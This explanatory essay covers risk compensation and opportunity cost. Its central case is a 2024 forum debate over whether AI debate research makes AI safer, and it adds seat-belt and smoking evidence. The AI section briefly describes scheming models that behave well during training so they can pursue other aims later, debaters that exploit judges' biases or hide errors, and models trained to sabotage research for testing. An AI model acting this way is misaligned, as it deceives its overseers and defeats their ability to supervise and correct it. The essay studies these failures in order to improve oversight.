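# Risk compensation and opportunity cost: two arguments that weak safety measures can do harm

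## How a weak safety measure can do harm

A safety measure is anything people do to make an accident, illness or other bad outcome less likely or less severe. Most measures lower a risk without removing it. Here, a measure is *weak* if it leaves much of the risk in place, and *strong* if it would lower the same risk much further but costs more or comes later. The labels are relative, so a handrail is weak compared with rebuilding the staircase.

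A weak safety measure is better than none if nothing else changes, and this is the usual argument for adopting one. Its *direct effect* is the reduction in risk it brings when people's behavior and the prospects of stronger measures stay the same. Two arguments hold that these often change. The *risk compensation* argument is that people take more risks when they are better protected. The *opportunity cost* argument is that a weak measure reduces the will to adopt a strong one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguished the two under these names in a 2024 online exchange about AI safety research, though both ideas are older.

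### Risk compensation

Risk compensation happens when the people a measure protects or enables act more dangerously because the measure has made doing so safer, or made it seem safer. Face masks are one example. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) had testers ask pedestrians in Paris for directions in the summer of 2021. The tester, with or without a surgical mask, stopped one metre away and stood still while an observer noted how close the pedestrian came. Over more than 4,500 interactions, pedestrians came an estimated 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the tester wore a mask. In a virtual-reality version with 64 participants, people approaching a stranger chose a distance 12 to 18% shorter if the stranger was masked.

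So masks do change people's behaviour. To test whether the change is large enough to matter, the same researchers modelled contagion using assumptions unfavourable to masks. They assumed that a mask only halves the risk at a given distance, and that people who already stand unusually close move another 15 centimetres closer because of it. Under these assumptions, those people were still safer with a mask than without one.

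That is *partial* compensation, in which changes in conduct offset some of the measure's direct effect. Compensation is *full* when they offset all of it, so that the risk returns to its original level, and *more than full* when the risk ends up higher than it was without the measure. The economist Philip Trammell uses the same scale in *notes on risk compensation*, and points out that safety improvements can therefore either reduce or increase accidents once users have adjusted.

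How much people adjust their behaviour in response to a safety measure varies widely. Hedlund's 2000 review, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises it, found compensation in some settings and none in others. The review named four influences: how visible the measure is, how much effect people think it has, whether they have a motive to behave differently, and how much control they have over the situation. Train passengers, for example, have little control over how the train is driven, so they have little opportunity to take more risks when its brakes are improved.

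### Opportunity cost

Here, the opportunity cost of a weak safety measure is how much it reduces the chance of a strong one. For example, a smoker worried about her health may be less likely to quit (the strong measure) if she switches to "light" cigarettes (the weak one).

Science News' *Smoke Screen* describes an analysis, led by Hilary Tindle of the University of Pittsburgh, of an American survey from 2000. More than a third of the roughly 12,000 smokers in the survey had regularly smoked light cigarettes to reduce the risk to their health. They were about 54% less likely to have quit than people who had smoked regular cigarettes. Pitt Chronicle's *Switching to Low-tar Cigarettes Halves Chance Of Quitting Smoking, Pitt Study Finds* describes a later study by Tindle of more than 31,000 smokers. Those who switched to a lighter brand partly because they wanted to quit were the most likely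 to try and the least likely to succeed. Tindle suggested that smokers may see the lighter brand as healthier, and so as an acceptable alternative to quitting.

These are surveys of smokers who chose their own brands. People who find quitting hardest may be more likely to choose light cigarettes, in which case the cigarettes aren't what keeps them from quitting. The findings also conflict. Tindle (2009), in *Unique Features of the 2003 Tobacco Use Supplement*, cites a 2003 study by Hyland and colleagues that found no effect on quitting. The example is useful because the mechanism, if it is real, would be simple. Light cigarettes turned out to be no safer than ordinary ones, so they had no direct benefit to offset the harm of any quitting they prevented.

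Economists use "opportunity cost" more broadly. Henderson, the editor of an economics encyclopedia, defines the opportunity cost of a resource as the value of its best alternative use. Someone who goes to a film when the next-best option was reading a book at home gives up the ticket price and the pleasure of the book. In this sense, every use of a scarce resource has an opportunity cost, and the alternative can be anything. The sense used for safety measures is narrower. If a town paints a cycle lane and therefore can't afford new library books, an economist would count the loss of the books, but the narrower sense excludes it because books do nothing for cyclists. It counts a loss only if the paint makes a separated lane with a kerb less likely. That might not happen, since a weak measure can also leave the chances of a strong one unchanged or even improve them.

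### Both effects in one formula

Let *q* be the chance that people adopt the strong measure. Then:

expected risk = (1 − *q*) × risk under the weak measure + *q* × risk under the strong measure

Risk compensation raises the first of the two risks. Opportunity cost lowers *q*.

A hypothetical factory has a 10% chance of a serious fire over the next decade. The strong measure, a sprinkler system, would cut that to 2%, and there is a 30% chance that the board will buy one. The weak measure, fire extinguishers, would cut the risk from 10% to 8% if nobody behaved differently. But once the extinguishers are installed, workers may keep more solvent on the shop floor, which would raise the risk from 8% to 9%. The board may also lose interest in sprinklers, lowering *q*, the chance that it buys them, from 30% to 10%.

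| Case | Fire risk without sprinklers | Chance of sprinklers (*q*) | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extinguishers | 10% | 30% | 7.6% |
| Extinguishers, nothing else changes | 8% | 30% | 6.2% |
| Extinguishers, more solvent on the floor | 9% | 30% | 6.9% |
| Extinguishers, the board loses interest | 8% | 10% | 7.4% |
| Extinguishers, both changes | 9% | 10% | 8.3% |

The first row is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2%, and the others are calculated the same way. With either change alone, the factory is still better off with extinguishers than without them, though only barely in the case of the distracted board, but with both changes it is worse off. The combined damage is 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the two separate effects added together (0.7 plus 1.2), because the solvent matters when the factory has no sprinklers, and the distracted board makes that more likely.

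The formula also gives the size each effect must reach for the extinguishers to do harm. If *q* doesn't change, compensation makes them harmful only when it is more than full, which here means a risk above 10%. If the workers' conduct doesn't change, *q* has to fall from 30% to below about 6.7%. But once compensation has cancelled half of the direct effect, any *q* below 20% is enough. Partial compensation can never make a measure harmful by itself, but it can do so in combination with an opportunity cost that would otherwise be too small to cause net harm.

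The argument from opportunity cost works only if the strong measure had a realistic chance of being adopted, because losing an unlikely measure adds little to expected risk. Suppose the sprinklers had only a 5% chance of being installed to begin with. Expected risk would be 9.6% without extinguishers and at most 8% with them, even if buying them ended any chance of getting sprinklers.

This simplified formula leaves out what the measures cost, when they become available, and the possibility that workers protected by sprinklers also grow careless.

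### Telling the two apart

The two effects are easy to confuse because both start from the same measure and end in more risk than its direct effect would predict. Two questions separate them. The first is whether conduct changes when the prospects of the strong measure are fixed. If the board has already decided whether to buy sprinklers, and workers still bring in more solvent once the extinguishers are up, that is risk compensation. The second is whether the prospects of the strong measure change when conduct is fixed. If a foreman keeps the amount of solvent constant, and the extinguishers still make the board less likely to buy sprinklers, that is opportunity cost. If the answer to both questions is yes, both effects are at work.

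The test is useful when one person does both things. A smoker who switches to light cigarettes and then smokes ten more a day is compensating. If she smokes the same number but puts off quitting, the light cigarettes have an opportunity cost. Putting off quitting is also dangerous, so someone could classify it as risky conduct (the 2024 exchange was partly about a disagreement of this kind). Under the test, it counts as an opportunity cost because the change was in her chance of taking the strong measure, quitting.

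Both effects often, but not always, work through *perceived risk*, meaning how dangerous the people who decide believe a situation to be. Perceived risk can fall by more or by less than the actual risk. In the virtual-reality experiment by Aranguren and colleagues, the participants whose estimate of infection fell most also came closest. For a participant whose estimate didn't change, the model predicted no credible change in distance. If Tindle is right about light cigarettes, their effect also depended on belief.

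People can also compensate without misjudging the risk. When a measure makes an activity safer, doing more of it can be sensible. If the extinguishers work, a manager who keeps more solvent at hand gets faster production for a risk he was already willing to accept. Trammell treats this as the basic case and misperception as a complication that can enlarge the effect, shrink it or leave it unchanged. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, makes a related distinction between risk compensation, in which people accept some perceived risk in return for benefits, and disinhibition, in which they stop restraining themselves, as a drunk person who no longer cares about the danger might.

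People can also compensate without knowing how well protected they are. In *Sunscreen use and intentional exposure to ultraviolet A and B radiation*, Autier, Doré and colleagues (2000) gave young holidaymakers sunscreen with a sun protection factor of either 10 or 30. Neither the participants nor the staff they dealt with knew which, and the trial's official purpose was to count moles. The group with the stronger cream sunbathed for a median of 3.0 hours a day, against 2.4 hours in the other group, presumably because their skin took longer to feel uncomfortable. With 58 people in the analysis, the difference was borderline (*P* = 0.054), though it largely matched the result of a trial from the year before. It was widest among those who never burned. About as many people burned in each group, 18 of 29 with the stronger cream and 17 of 29 with the weaker. This is roughly what we would expect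 if longer sunbathing fully offset the stronger cream's extra protection against sunburn, but the sample is far too small to establish that.

Opportunity cost can also arise when everyone still believes the danger is as great as before. After buying extinguishers, the board may be just as worried about fire but have spent its safety budget. Or it may have the money but consider only one fire-safety proposal a year, and the extinguishers were this year's. In a negotiation, a union may get extinguishers only by agreeing to stop asking for sprinklers. In cases like these, telling people the truth about the remaining risk would not restore the lost chance, though it might for the smoker.

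### Moral hazard, crowding out and stepping stones

*Moral hazard* is taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Some writers use the term as a synonym for risk compensation, as does *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, but the two have different causes. Fire insurance shifts the loss to the insurer without making a fire less likely or less destructive, so an owner who grows careless because he is insured shows moral hazard. If he grows careless because he has fire extinguishers, that is risk compensation, and he may bear the whole loss himself.

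*Crowding out* is the broader idea that one effort or policy can reduce the supply of another, or the support for it. Opportunity cost, as used here, is the kind of crowding out in which a weak measure displaces a strong one. In another kind, one modest precaution displaces another, as when the factory buys extinguishers and lets the night watchman go. Losing the watchman raises the first risk in the formula but doesn't change *q*, because the sprinklers are no less likely than before. Trammell makes a similar distinction for AI developers, using "crowding out" when outside safety work leads a developer to do less of its own and "risk compensation" when it leads the developer to build more capable systems.

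The reverse of opportunity cost is the *stepping-stone effect*, in which a weak measure makes a strong one more likely, raising *q* in the formula. For example, *Does reduced smoking if you can’t stop make any difference?* gives several reasons why cutting down might help people quit. It is an easier goal, and reaching it may encourage a smoker to try for more. Cutting down may also weaken the addiction, making withdrawal milder when the smoker stops. *National Smoking Cessation Services (NSCS) enrollment*, a study of Korean smokers, gives reasons to doubt this. Smokers who are satisfied with partial progress may be more likely to relapse, and most population studies favour stopping abruptly.

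Randomised trials published up to 2015 don't settle whether cutting down makes smokers less likely to quit. *Effect of Smoking Reduction Therapy on Smoking Cessation* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2015) pooled 14 trials with 7,981 smokers who had no intention of quitting. Smokers given help with cutting down plus medication, such as nicotine gum, were about twice as likely to quit as those given the same help plus a placebo, and about twice as likely as those given nothing. This is evidence against the fear that cutting down always hinders quitting, but the medication may have caused the difference. Only one trial compared help with cutting down alone to no help. In that trial, 11 of 164 smokers quit with help and 7 of 156 quit without it, a result compatible with anything from about half the usual rate of quitting to nearly four times it.

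## The 2024 dispute over AI debate research

In AI debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who may know less than either of them decides which is right. Researchers study it as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In July 2024, a forum post about one such study led to an exchange between Shah and a critic over whether this research makes anyone safer.

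### How debate works

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding them for answers that people rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Once a model writes proofs or software that the raters can't follow, they may give high ratings to answers that merely look right. The problem of giving such a model accurate feedback is called *scalable oversight*. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a solution in 2018, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still lists it among the primary approaches.

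A developer gives two copies of a model the same question and assigns each a different answer. Over a few rounds, each copy argues for its answer and points out mistakes in the other's argument. A judge reads the transcript and picks a winner, which the developer rewards in training. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw. The judge then only has to recognise a flaw that the opponent has pointed out. If arguing honestly wins debates, models trained this way could become honest. Buhl and colleagues' *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) starts from this idea.

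In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with weaker language models standing in for human judges. They compared it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and with letting the judge answer alone. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. Debate also beat answering alone when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. On tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate made little or no difference. The researchers called the results weakly promising. They had only prompted models to debate and hadn't yet trained any on the judge's verdicts.

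More recent results are also mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific topic, before and after reading a debate. About half of the participants began with a false belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. Guessing would score 50%, so the participants were still often wrong after debate. With AI judges, the effect varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop of borderline significance.

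Debate also seems to work less well as the gap between model and supervisor grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger. On this evidence, debate is a weak measure that may catch some errors a judge would otherwise reward but leaves many in place.

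### Perceived risk and actual risk

Kenton, Shah and most of their co-authors summarised their study in a post of the same title on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, on 8 July 2024. In a comment collected in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, Joe Collman asked why they expected research on debate to make people safer. He expected the research to produce something that many people thought worked, but that then failed catastrophically, before it produced something that did work. He wrote that debate might remove some failures, but that people might also trust it too much and take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

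Later in the thread, Collman argued that people understand AI much less well than most technologies they build, so they overlook or underestimate many of the ways it could go wrong. Some safety research fixes only the failures they understand, which lowers perceived risk much more than actual risk. He granted that people may overestimate other AI risks, but he didn't think the errors would cancel out, since being too careful around fire doesn't stop anyone from drowning.

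Suppose a model has ten equally dangerous faults and its developers know about four. Research helps them fix three of those. They believe they have removed 75% of the danger, but they have removed only 30%. If they planned to release the model once the danger had fallen by half, they now release it with seven faults remaining.

Debate researchers have worked on known faults such as obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides an error in an argument so long that the honest debater can't find it, and judge hacking, in which debaters learn to exploit the judge's biases. Collman was more worried about *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Fabien Roger, another commenter, thought debate might work even on schemers slightly smarter than people, because training would force them to argue as convincingly as they could on most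 questions. This would fail on tasks where the model never tries the better behaviour, since training would have nothing to reward. Roger also thought researchers could check much of this by training models to sabotage research and testing countermeasures against them. If he was right, scheming is a poor example of a failure nobody can see, though there may be better ones.

Collman expected AI companies and governments, rather than the people using AI products, to take more risks. In his version of the seat-belt comparison, he worried about what car designers and regulators would do once seat belts existed. He was especially concerned about people who are slightly overconfident, because a single developer could cause a catastrophe that affects everyone. He wrote that he would be much less worried if only researchers as cautious as Shah were going to use the results.

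A developer could also take more risk without misjudging it. In a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger describes a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, meaning one that doesn't do what its developers intend, because it isn't useful. A better-aligned system is useful enough to make money, which gives developers a reason to deploy it before it is trustworthy. A developer may know the system isn't trustworthy and deploy it anyway because most of the possible loss falls on other people, which combines risk compensation with moral hazard.

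Collman also pointed to Andrew Critch's *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, published the month before. Critch argues that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and for what. For instance, when companies get better at making a model do what they want, they almost immediately use this to ship products faster. Shah agreed that risk compensation *could* make safety work harmful, but said Critch's post established only that. He didn't think the effect was large enough to change which research people should do.

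### "Proves too much"

Shah first replied that Collman's objection seemed to apply to all alignment work. As he understood it, Collman was saying that some fatal failure will always remain, so researchers should leave other failures unsolved in the hope that these would build the political will to stop AI development. Shah thought this argument worked only if catastrophe was certain. If catastrophe was only possible, he argued, removing some of the failures would make it less likely, and anyone who expected risk compensation to reverse that benefit should explain why.

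Collman answered that he wasn't against safety work and was claiming only that catastrophe might happen. He wanted risk compensation to be a large factor in deciding *which* safety work to do, and thought few researchers took it seriously enough.

Shah still saw no reason to give it that much weight. He said that people in other safety fields mostly hadn't thought about risk compensation and had reduced risk anyway. He gave seat belts as an example but admitted he hadn't looked into it. (Economists have disputed since the 1970s how seat belts affect driving.) Shah objected that Collman's reasoning *proves too much*, meaning that it would also lead to the clearly false conclusion that most safety work in most earlier fields did more harm than good.

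Collman agreed that safety work in other fields had usually reduced risk, so he needed to say what was different about AI. He gave several reasons:

- People can build AI systems without understanding them, whereas companies and regulators are used to assuming that whoever can build something understands it.
- One failure could be unrecoverable. In most fields, accidents lead people to correct both the design and their estimate of the danger.
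- The most worrying systems are very general, which makes it hard to list every way they could fail.
- A new generation of AI can often do kinds of things that the last one couldn't, so experience with older systems is a worse guide than it is with, say, cars.

Shah replied that these were claims about AI, and that Collman hadn't explained why they should make risk compensation large. Collman pointed to the gap between perceived and actual risk. On this account, compensation would be large if people misjudged the fall in risk by much more than drivers do, even if they reacted no more strongly than drivers to a given fall in perceived risk.

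This answers the objection that the argument proves too much. An argument that depends on poor understanding and weak feedback doesn't imply that seat belts are harmful, because crashes happen every day and people count them. Collman said that for moderate disasters caused by misuse, other fields would be a reasonable guide and he would expect debate to be beneficial. But this doesn't show that debate research is harmful. Unless the research also did harm in some other way, developers would have to take enough extra risk to more than cancel its safety benefit, and we can't infer how much more risk they will take from a large misjudgement alone (Trammell's model addresses that question). Neither Collman nor Shah offered an estimate. Shah thought that comparisons with other fields were often poor guides, but that reasoning from first principles was often worse. Collman agreed that most such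 reasoning about any given question is terrible, but said it may still be the only way to predict something this unfamiliar.

### Four factors

Shah thought that part of Collman's case was about opportunity cost, not risk compensation. Collman had suggested rethinking how institutions manage risk, and had named research he preferred over debate. His examples included "guaranteed safe AI", which aims to prove mathematically that a system meets a safety specification, and the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He liked these partly because he expected them to expose deep problems, and so make it clear that nobody has a solution yet. Shah saw this as a proposal to do something that would take more resources and increase safety more.

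He said the key factors in such an argument were how much *will* there is to make large sacrifices for safety, how much *time* remains to do and apply the research, and how *feasible* the stronger measure is. He was more optimistic about will and time than he thought most safety researchers at AI companies were, but he tended to be pessimistic about feasibility. He therefore didn't see opportunity cost as a big reason to stop existing work.

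Collman replied that Shah had missed an obvious fourth factor, which is how much safety the weak and strong measures each provide. In the formula for expected risk, this factor determines the two risks that *q*, the chance that people adopt the strong measure, weights, whereas Shah's factors all help determine *q* itself. Two people can therefore agree on all of Shah's factors and still disagree about whether debate research is worth doing.

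Collman also asked whether "not especially realistic" meant a 15% chance with great effort, or 1%. Shah said it depended on the measure. He put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research and development, including academic research, below 5%. He thought it should probably be below 1%, but he hesitated to give such small probabilities for any claim about society. He thought there was a well under 1% chance that people would soon build transformative AI under the strictest specifications in the guaranteed-safe approach. He said the claims about guaranteed safe AI and ARC's work in general weren't precise enough for him to give a probability. Collman said the numbers didn't seem foolish to him.

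### Why low odds cap the opportunity cost

At worst, a weak measure takes *q* to zero, so:

largest possible loss = *q* × (risk under the weak measure − risk under the strong measure)

In the factory example, the risk of fire is 10% with no measures, 8% with extinguishers and 2% with sprinklers. Suppose the chance of getting sprinklers is 1%, the upper end of Shah's lower figure for a ban. If buying extinguishers doesn't change that chance, it cuts the expected risk from 9.92% to 7.94%, a direct gain of 1.98 percentage points. If it removes any chance of sprinklers, the expected risk is 8% instead, so the opportunity cost is at most 0.06 points.

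| Chance of sprinklers without extinguishers (*q*) | Direct gain from extinguishers (points) | Largest possible loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 1.90 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 30% | 1.40 | 1.80 |

With these risks, opportunity cost alone can make the extinguishers harmful only if the sprinklers had more than a 25% chance. Shah puts the chance of a ban far below that.

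But the result also depends on Collman's fourth factor. Suppose the extinguishers are nearly useless and cut the risk only from 10% to 9.95%. At *q* = 1%, the factory's expected risk is 9.92% without them and 9.95% with them if buying them ends any chance of sprinklers. The low odds of sprinklers keep the loss small, but it still slightly exceeds the gain from the extinguishers. Collman saw debate in a similar way. After hearing Shah's odds, he said that they disagreed mainly about how necessary the stronger measures were, rather than how likely.

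The cap also applies only to the strong measure whose odds go into the formula. A complete ban is an extreme case, and less drastic measures, such as a requirement to slow down, could have much better odds. Shah gave no figures for those measures. Low odds also do not limit risk compensation, because people can take more risk under the weak measure no matter how unlikely the strong one is.

When Collman asked Shah for a number, he also asked whether all the existing work on weak measures was part of the reason strong ones looked unrealistic. The *q* that sets the cap is the chance the strong measure would have had *without* the weak one, but Shah was estimating it after researchers had worked on weak measures for years. If the factory already has extinguishers and the chance of sprinklers is now 1%, that chance may have been higher without the extinguishers. With the original figures, though,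 the extinguishers did net harm only if the chance would otherwise have been above about 26%.

Shah didn't think that weak safety work was a big factor. He agreed that methods for making models follow instructions, including training on human ratings, had mattered, but he thought developers would have found something like them sooner or later.

Collman also argued that research sends a signal. If people with influence in government see many company safety teams pursuing the same approach, he expected most of them to conclude that the field thinks it will make AI acceptably safe. They would be less likely to guess that the researchers considered it inadequate and had little hope of getting anything stronger adopted. Shah, who had warned that he wouldn't respond to everything, didn't address this point. The signal could plausibly lower *q* even if debate never works well enough for anyone to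 use. Collman himself proposed a fairly easy remedy, which is for researchers who think their approach is merely the best they can get to say so clearly and loudly. To the extent that this works, the signal gives researchers a reason to describe debate research differently but little reason to stop it.

### One act, two arguments

Collman didn't accept that he had switched arguments. He considered failing to bring about stronger safety measures to be one of the risky things people do when they feel safer. He gave a chain of five steps:

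1. People do *x*.
2. Doing *x* reduces perceived risk.
3. Another action, *y*, was possible only if perceived risk was higher than it is now.
4. So people can no longer do *y*.
5. Not doing *y* is risky.

For example, *x* could be debate research and *y* an international treaty to limit AI development. Governments might sign the treaty only if they were frightened enough, and debate research could reassure them so that they don't sign. By the definitions used here, this would be an opportunity cost, because the research made the treaty less likely. It would also fit Collman's definition of risk compensation, because lower perceived risk led to dangerous conduct.

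Three of his six examples of risky conduct are risk compensation: developing more capable AI faster, trusting AI systems too much in unfamiliar situations, and trusting too much in what researchers produce with AI help. The other three are opportunity costs: not pushing for stronger safety measures, not pushing for international coordination, and spending too little on more principled alignment research.

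If a ban had a 1% chance of happening, losing that chance does the same harm whether we call it opportunity cost or risk compensation, and the cap still applies. But the label affects what counts as evidence. A study of how fast people drive when they wear seat belts is weak evidence about whether governments will sign a treaty.

Shah responded to step 2 and what follows from it. He thought perceived risk had very little causal effect on the acts he called opportunity costs, so it was a mistake to treat them as risk compensation. If lower perceived risk led people to act more dangerously, higher perceived risk should lead them to act more safely. Yet he thought that stopping all work on building safe AI that day would have very little effect on how fast the world pushed ahead with capabilities. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about this prediction.

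This is a reasonable check on the claim that feeling safer makes developers speed up. It is a weaker check on the five-step chain, where *y* requires perceived risk to be above some level. Alarm could rise a long way without producing a treaty and then suddenly produce one, in which case a little reassurance at the wrong moment would matter a great deal. Collman's objection was different. He agreed with Shah's prediction but called it too coarse. He never expected worry to slow the most reckless companies. He was thinking about futures that might go well, where the people making the important decisions might be cautious enough for their view of the risk to affect what they did.

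### The crux

While explaining this, Collman wrote that he expected catastrophe unless there were "impressive levels of international coordination". Shah thought this was where they really disagreed. He accepted that if no technical work can save people without huge levels of coordination, then much technical work, including debate, looks harmful because it reduces the will to coordinate. But he didn't share the premise. He argued that even in a free-for-all, researchers can lower the probability of catastrophe by producing technical work that developers use.

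Collman's claim was a little narrower than Shah's version of it. He meant the amount of technical work that people could realistically do, on current research agendas, in the time available. He said that with 25 years to get things right, he would probably be keen on most hands-on approaches, including debate. He also took seriously the plan of using AI assistants to help solve alignment, and guessed that there was perhaps a 25% chance that a low-risk way of doing this existed without a huge slowdown. He was much more pessimistic about whether people would find and follow it, and even 10% seemed high to him. But he didn't think current technical work would make much difference in a world without coordination, except by revealing near misses, and he thought work that hid the symptoms of deeper problems was probably harmful. In another thread, Collman guessed that most technical AI safety work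 does more harm than good in expectation, and said he wanted researchers to make a clearer case for their own work.

Shah replied that, apart from minor caveats, the crux was the one he had pointed to in his first comment. He had said there that he probably wouldn't engage with the view that all current work towards safer AI is harmful, because in his experience such discussions were rarely useful. Collman agreed that continuing was unlikely to resolve much, and suggested that researchers put more effort into finding out how debate could fail. They still disagreed about whether technical work could substantially reduce the risk without wide coordination, which Shah thought was possible and Collman thought was unlikely.

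## Car safety rules and how drivers responded

Shah offered seat belts as an example of people reducing a risk without much thought for risk compensation. Road safety researchers had been thinking about it since at least 1938, when Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes wouldn't in themselves make driving safer, because a driver soon learns how quickly the car can stop and then leaves the same relative margin as before. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), Evans pairs this with a 1949 remark by Smeed, who agreed that drivers would tend to use better roads to go faster but saw no reason why this should always lead to exactly as many accidents as before.

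Evans turns their disagreement into a scale:

actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × expected change in safety

The expected change is the direct effect, and *f* measures how people respond. *f* is 0 if nobody drives differently, between 0 and −1 if compensation is partial, −1 if it is full, and below −1 if it is more than full. If *f* is above 0, the safety measure makes people more careful and works better than the engineers predicted.

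### Peltzman's 1975 study

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit certain safety features. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Most of these protect people during a crash but don't prevent one.

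In the economist Sam Peltzman's model, drivers want safety, but they also want what he called driving intensity, meaning things like speed and thrills. More intensity brings a higher chance of dying. Safety features reduce that added risk, so drivers choose more intensity, much as people might buy more petrol when it gets cheaper. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the idea to Lave and Weber in 1970 and credits Peltzman with working it out more fully.

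Economists often credit Gordon Tullock with a thought experiment in which a spike on the steering wheel points at the driver's chest. Almost everyone would slow down and keep further from the car in front. Padding the wheel is the opposite change, so it should make people at least slightly less careful. But the spike shows only that *f* isn't always zero. It would make a minor bump fatal, and the driver would see it for the whole journey. Padding makes a difference only in a crash, which most drivers don't expect to have. Vrolix (2006) also points out in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that the model doesn't predict how much of the benefit drivers will give up.

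Peltzman used American accident data for 1947 to 1972 to test whether the safety rules had saved lives. He estimated how the death rate had varied with economic and other conditions before the rules, and used this to predict the death rate after them. If the rules had saved lives, fewer people should have died than he predicted, but he found no such gap. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that accidents causing only property damage had become more common.

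On Evans's scale, that is an *f* of −1 for road deaths as a whole, but the value differs between drivers and pedestrians. In Peltzman's account, drivers were safer than before and could also drive faster, while pedestrians faced the faster cars with no added protection. In a separate monograph on the same rules, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman was more guarded, describing the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

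The prediction is the weak point, because anything else that raised deaths after the mid-1960s, and that the equation left out or got slightly wrong, would look like drivers cancelling the benefit of the rules. National totals also mix new cars, which had the features, with older ones that didn't. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found nearly the opposite, that the rules had done a lot to reduce deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting.

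Robertson, a persistent critic, had already contrasted Peltzman's result with studies that found large reductions in occupant deaths, in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977). His *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 individual vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978. After adjusting for the type and age of the vehicle, Robertson estimated that about 37,000 more people would have died over those four years without the federal standards. Cars built to the standards were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's account predicts more. Robertson did not adjust for differences between drivers, which could explain some of the reduction in deaths, but they would have to be very large to explain all of it.

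### Seat belt laws

Pedestrian deaths are useful for testing risk compensation. Deaths among car occupants reflect both the protection a seat belt gives its wearer and any change in driving. Belts don't protect pedestrians, so if wearing one makes people drive worse, more pedestrians should die as belt use rises.

Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), ran this test on all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to wear seat belts where driving is dangerous, which may explain why a simple comparison links higher belt use to more deaths both inside and outside cars. Some earlier studies had found the same link and taken it as evidence of compensation. To separate the effect of belts from the effect of danger, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt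 use that the laws caused. States passed these laws in different years, largely for political reasons that had little to do with the number of deaths.

With those corrections, a 10% rise in belt use (from 50% of people to 55%, say) reduced occupant deaths by about 1.3%. For people outside cars, the estimate was 0.4% fewer deaths, with a margin of error from nearly 3% fewer to 2% more. That range allows for some compensation, but not much. Roughly 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died each year, so the rise in belt use would save about 465 occupants and, at the worst end of the range, lead to about 100 more deaths among people outside cars. The 465 is already net of any occupants who died because belted drivers crashed more often.

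Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. They traced the difference to the government's figure for belt use rather than to reckless driving. That figure came from drivers in fatal crashes and didn't match roadside counts.

In one version of their analysis, however, deaths outside cars were about 8% higher in states with *primary* enforcement, where police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. The increase did not appear in another version, and they didn't explain it. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*. They found that primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%, and the 8% increase disappeared in the longer data. Most of their estimates for people outside cars were close to zero. But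 when they gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose after states moved from weaker to primary enforcement in three of four versions. Drivers may therefore compensate somewhat, though not enough for the effect to show up reliably.

The longer data also help show whether the benefit fades as drivers get used to feeling safer, which might take years. In the main analysis, occupant deaths were about 5% lower in the year a primary law took effect and nearly 9% lower four or more years later. Rising belt use could be hiding some fading, but deaths outside cars didn't rise either.

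Smaller experiments have had conflicting results. Evans cites a test-track study in which drivers didn't change speed when they put on a belt or took it off. *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN, describes a Dutch study on real roads. People who habitually refused to wear belts put one on at the experimenter's request, and then drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. These "hard-core" non-users may respond more than most people. They were also noticing an unfamiliar strap, and the study doesn't show how they would drive after wearing it for a year.

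Evans put *f* for compulsory belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2, which means that drivers either cancel at most a tenth of the benefit or become slightly more careful. He suggested that fastening a belt might remind people that they could crash. The results of the two later studies can be explained without a much larger response, and Shah's example holds up better than Peltzman's early results suggest.

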